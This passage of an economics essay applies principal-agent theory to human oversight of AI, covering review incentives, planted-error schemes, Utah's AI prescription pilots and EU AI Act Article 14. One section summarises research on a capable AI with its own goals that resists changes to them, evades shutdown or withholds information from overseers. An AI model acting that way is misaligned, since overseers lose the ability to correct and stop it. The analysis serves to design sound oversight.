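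The loss could also build up slowly. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model workers who develop skill through effort. A better AI makes workers more productive at a given skill level, but it can lower productivity in the long run because they practise less. They cite a trial in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17 percent lower on a later test of what they had learned. An hour-long experiment like Dell'Acqua's would miss most of this effect.

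## What the argument means for human oversight

Human oversight means that a person can review, correct or stop what an AI decides. An overseer receives the AI's proposal and decides whether to approve it, whereas the worker in Athey, Bryan and Gans's model searches for good options himself, alongside the AI.

It matters whose money is at stake. A shop owner who approves an AI's purchase orders pays for the bad ones herself, so she is the principal. If an employee approves the orders for her, a bad one hurts him only to the extent that it reduces his pay or makes him feel guilty.

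### When the principal checks the AI herself

The 1997 model fits the shop owner if the AI takes the subordinate's place. Then α is the share of her best payoff, B, that she gets from the AI's proposal, and e is the probability that the AI finds something to propose. As before, she checks a decision until the marginal cost of checking equals (1 − αe)B. If B is 1 and learning the answer with probability E costs her E²/2, she chooses E = 1 − αe.

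| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds a proposal | 50% | 95% |
| α | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| She knows the answer herself | 60% | about 10% |
| She approves a proposal she has not examined | 20% | about 86% |
| Her payoff after the cost of checking | 0.58 | 0.91 |

With the stronger AI she still has formal authority over everything, but the AI has real authority over about 86 percent of decisions.

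Many overseers start checking only after they receive a proposal. Aghion and Tirole also consider this sequence, in which the overseer has even less reason to check. Because she already has a proposal, she gains only (1 − α)B by learning the answer. She would look into 20 percent of proposals when α is 0.8 and 5 percent when it is 0.95.

She is much better off with the stronger AI, and the benefit of checking more would not justify the effort, so none of this is careless. But the calculation assumes that she knows α and that no proposal harms her.

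Suppose she believes α is 0.95 when it is really 0.5. She keeps checking about 10 percent of cases and gets 0.52. If she knew the true value, she would check about 53 percent and get 0.61.

Harmful proposals matter more. Suppose that one proposal in 50 costs her 20 times what her best option would bring, and the rest are as good as before. An unexamined proposal is then worth 0.53 on average instead of 0.95, and she should examine half of all cases. At her old rate of checking, she would catch a harmful proposal in advance only about once per 500 proposals. If one in 20 were that harmful, approving proposals without examining them would lose her money on average, and she should refuse any she had not examined.

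A manager who buys a commercial AI may have little idea what α is. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave 20 business decisions with two options each to GPT, Claude and two versions of Llama, one from before the training that instils the developer's values and one from after it. The trained Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it, and the commercial models were at least as rigid. In a separate ranking task, the training also changed which stakeholders the model favoured. The vendor therefore sets part of α, and the buyer can't renegotiate it. Park also argues that an AI that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers sign off on every decision.

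### An AI with goals of its own

So far the AI's proposals have differed from the principal's wishes, but the AI has not reacted to her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, consider an AI that reacts to people's attempts to control it. They compare specifying an AI's goals to writing an employment contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, and for similar reasons the goals developers give an AI will differ from what people want. A capable enough AI might then act strategically to protect its goals, for instance by resisting changes to them or evading shutdown.

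Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the 1997 model with the AI as the agent. Researchers studying how to shut AIs down had usually assumed that an AI predicts human intervention from people's past behavior. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the AI's beliefs about what the human knows should matter too, because a person who can stop the AI but doesn't know when to is not much of an obstacle. Designers then face a trade-off, since people need information for meaningful oversight, but an AI that expects well-informed people to overrule it may have less reason to learn about its surroundings.

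A more capable AI may also have less reason to tell its overseers what it knows. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can give his boss information that makes her own checking easier. He gains from this only if β, the share of his best payoff that he gets from her favourite option, is greater than e, the probability that he finds the answer, because he loses real authority whenever she finds it. An AI that finds the answer 95 percent of the time would therefore want to help her check only if her favourite option gave it more than 95 percent of its best payoff. On this account, overseers should expect less voluntary help from a more capable AI, unless its goals are very close to theirs.

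Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this part of their argument speculative. The claim about information seems more likely to hold than the claim about effort. A human subordinate searches less because searching is tiresome, and an AI may not find it tiresome.

An AI might reveal its goals by how willingly it asks for human input. If its goals match the human's, it loses little when she substitutes her own choice. Counting its requests would not be enough, though, because an AI could ask only about decisions where it already agreed with her.

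### When the overseer is an employee

An employee who reviews an AI's work has less reason to look for mistakes when the AI makes fewer of them. In 2025, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described this as the human-AI contracting paradox, in which it costs more to keep someone checking the AI as it becomes more reliable.

Suppose a reviewer gets a reward for every task that ends up correct. If he makes effort e, he catches an AI mistake with probability e, at a cost to himself of e²/2 per task. His effort changes his pay only when the AI is wrong, so he chooses e equal to the error rate times the reward. To keep his effort at 0.5, the firm has to pay:

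| AI error rate | Reward per correct task | Expected pay per task | Expected pay per mistake caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 999,500 |

The effort itself costs him only 0.125 per task. Nearly all the money rewards him for tasks that the AI got right without him.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this problem arises under many pay schemes. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, expected pay has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Under the broader class of rules in which more correct answers never reduce pay, including random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons with other reviewers, the required pay may grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

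The argument depends heavily on the assumption that pay can't be negative. If the error rate were 1 percent and the firm could fine the reviewer 50 for every wrong answer, he would make the same effort, and a flat fee of 0.40 per task would cover his average fine of 0.25 and the cost of his effort. But one fine would wipe out his fees for 125 tasks, and at an error rate of 0.1 percent the fine would have to be 500. Few employees could pay that. Professionals who can lose their licence or face a lawsuit are closer to the case where pay can be negative.

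The proof of the general result also assumes that a single payment rule has to work at every error rate. A firm that adapts the rule to the error rate can do better. At a 1 percent error rate, a bonus of about 82 for getting 100 tasks in a row right also keeps effort at 0.5, and it costs only about 0.50 per task. As the AI improved, the firm would have to lengthen the run and raise the bonus. However, the firm must find out whether all 100 answers were right, and a reviewer who realises that he has missed an error has no reason to keep checking.

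The theory also assumes that reviewers care only about money and their own effort. The people in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's experiment hurried when the AI was certain, but they did not stop reading. So the theory correctly predicts that reviewers check less, but it probably overstates the drop.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's partly AI-written summary of Bastani and Cachon's work lists three ways a firm might respond. The firm can limit or delay its use of AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The third option is the deliberately weaker AI discussed earlier, and it rests on the same weak evidence. A more promising suggestion in the summary is to use AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, so that people know which work to check.

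### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy. The firm deliberately puts wrong AI answers into a small share of tasks, without telling the reviewer which ones, and pays him a bonus for each planted error he corrects. This gives him a reason to check that doesn't depend on how often the AI fails on its own.

In the example, if the firm plants errors in 5 percent of tasks and pays 10 for each one he catches, he again chooses an effort of 0.5. He catches half of the planted errors, so the bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per task, whether the AI's own error rate is 10 percent or 0.1 percent. The firm also has to prepare the planted cases and make sure nobody acts on their wrong answers.

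Planting cases fails completely if reviewers can spot them before doing any work, because they will then check only those. If reviewers can spot only some of them, they still check other tasks, but with less effort. For example, if a reviewer thinks an ordinary-looking task has a 4 percent chance of being planted, rather than 5 percent, his effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes as planted errors, since these look exactly like real failures. The alternative is to alter correct answers, which produces as many planted errors as the firm wants, but they may look artificial. Altered answers can still be useful where mistakes are hard to find but easy to fix, as in proofreading, so long as finding a planted mistake takes the same careful reading as finding a real one.

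If the planted errors are mistakes the AI used to make, reviewers could become very good at catching last year's errors, but a new model may fail in new ways. Planted errors also turn oversight into what Aghion and Tirole call monitoring, where somebody knows in advance what counts as wrong. They therefore can't be used to reward a reviewer for noticing a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

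There is also no evidence yet that the scheme works on real reviewers. Yin and colleagues found that it cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80 percent on survey data and 70 percent on protein data. But the reviewers in these tests were simulated, and they responded to bonuses much as they should in theory.

### Approving first, reviewing later

A principal can keep some control without approving every decision. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the agent can act without permission and the principal can step in afterwards at some loss to herself. Suppose that reversing a decision lowers her payoff by 3, and that a better option would raise it by 1 in most cases but by 10 in a few. She will then reverse only those few. The agent keeps more of his initiative than if he needed permission each time, and she keeps more control than if she could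 never intervene.

Utah is trying something similar with medical prescriptions. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

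The physician begins with formal authority over each prescription and moves to contingent delegation after 100 patients. The weekly sample is close to full delegation, since most prescriptions then go out without a physician seeing them. Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, follows the same pattern with larger numbers. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively.

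The early stages let the physician learn how good the AI's proposals are before relying on them. The shop owner lacked that knowledge. But 100 patients are too few to show much about rare failures. An AI that prescribes badly for one patient in 100 has a 37 percent chance of getting through the first stage without a bad prescription. By the 500th patient, that chance is below 1 percent. An AI that prescribes badly for one patient in 1,000 still has a 61 percent chance of a clean record after 500 patients. These figures assume that the physician catches every mistake, and the contracting paradox is a reason to doubt that.

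Later review also works only if someone can still undo the decision. A patient can stop using an acne cream, but a physician can't take back a severe reaction. Limiting Nolla's AI to a short list of topical treatments helps, and Aghion and Tirole mention rules that restrict what a subordinate may do as a way of raising α. The same review timetable would be much riskier for drugs that can do lasting harm with one dose.

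The Utah Department of Commerce's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. If the company has to pay for bad prescriptions, it gains more from careful review. It still has to give the reviewing physician a reason to be careful, perhaps by planting errors in the weekly sample.

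### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit and education. The Act, adopted in 2024, originally applied this requirement to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

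The article gives the overseer considerable formal authority. Providers must design the system so that the overseer can decide not to use it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

It also deals with information. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

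These duties should make checking easier, and the attention condition gives a rough estimate of how much that helps. If better tools made the stronger AI half as hard to check, the shop owner would know the answer in about 20 percent of cases instead of 10, but she would still approve unexamined proposals in about 76 percent. Information about the AI's weak points could help more, because it would correct a mistaken estimate of α and show her which cases deserve her time. A reminder about over-reliance doesn't change how much she gains from checking or how hard it is.

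*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) offers a useful standard for judging such rules. Zheng, Pan and Lan argue that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise approval may become a formality, and the person may be blamed for results that no human really controlled. They add that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably made people and AI perform better together. On paper, Article 14 goes a fair way towards meeting this standard. But much depends on whether the overseer has enough time to use these powers, and the article sets no minimum time per decision or maximum number of cases.

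The article doesn't regulate overseers' incentives either. An employer can comply while paying overseers by the number of cases they clear, or treating every override as a delay they must justify. The article also doesn't require anyone to measure how many of the AI's mistakes the overseers catch.

Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. But Aghion and Tirole show that when several principals share the payoff from a decision, each may leave the checking to the others. With the weaker AI in the table, a single principal knows the answer 60 percent of the time. If two principals split the payoff equally, the chance that at least one of them knows it is only 41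 percent. Separate verification helps only if each person has their own reason to look carefully. An employer could provide one by planting false matches among the cases and recording who catches them.
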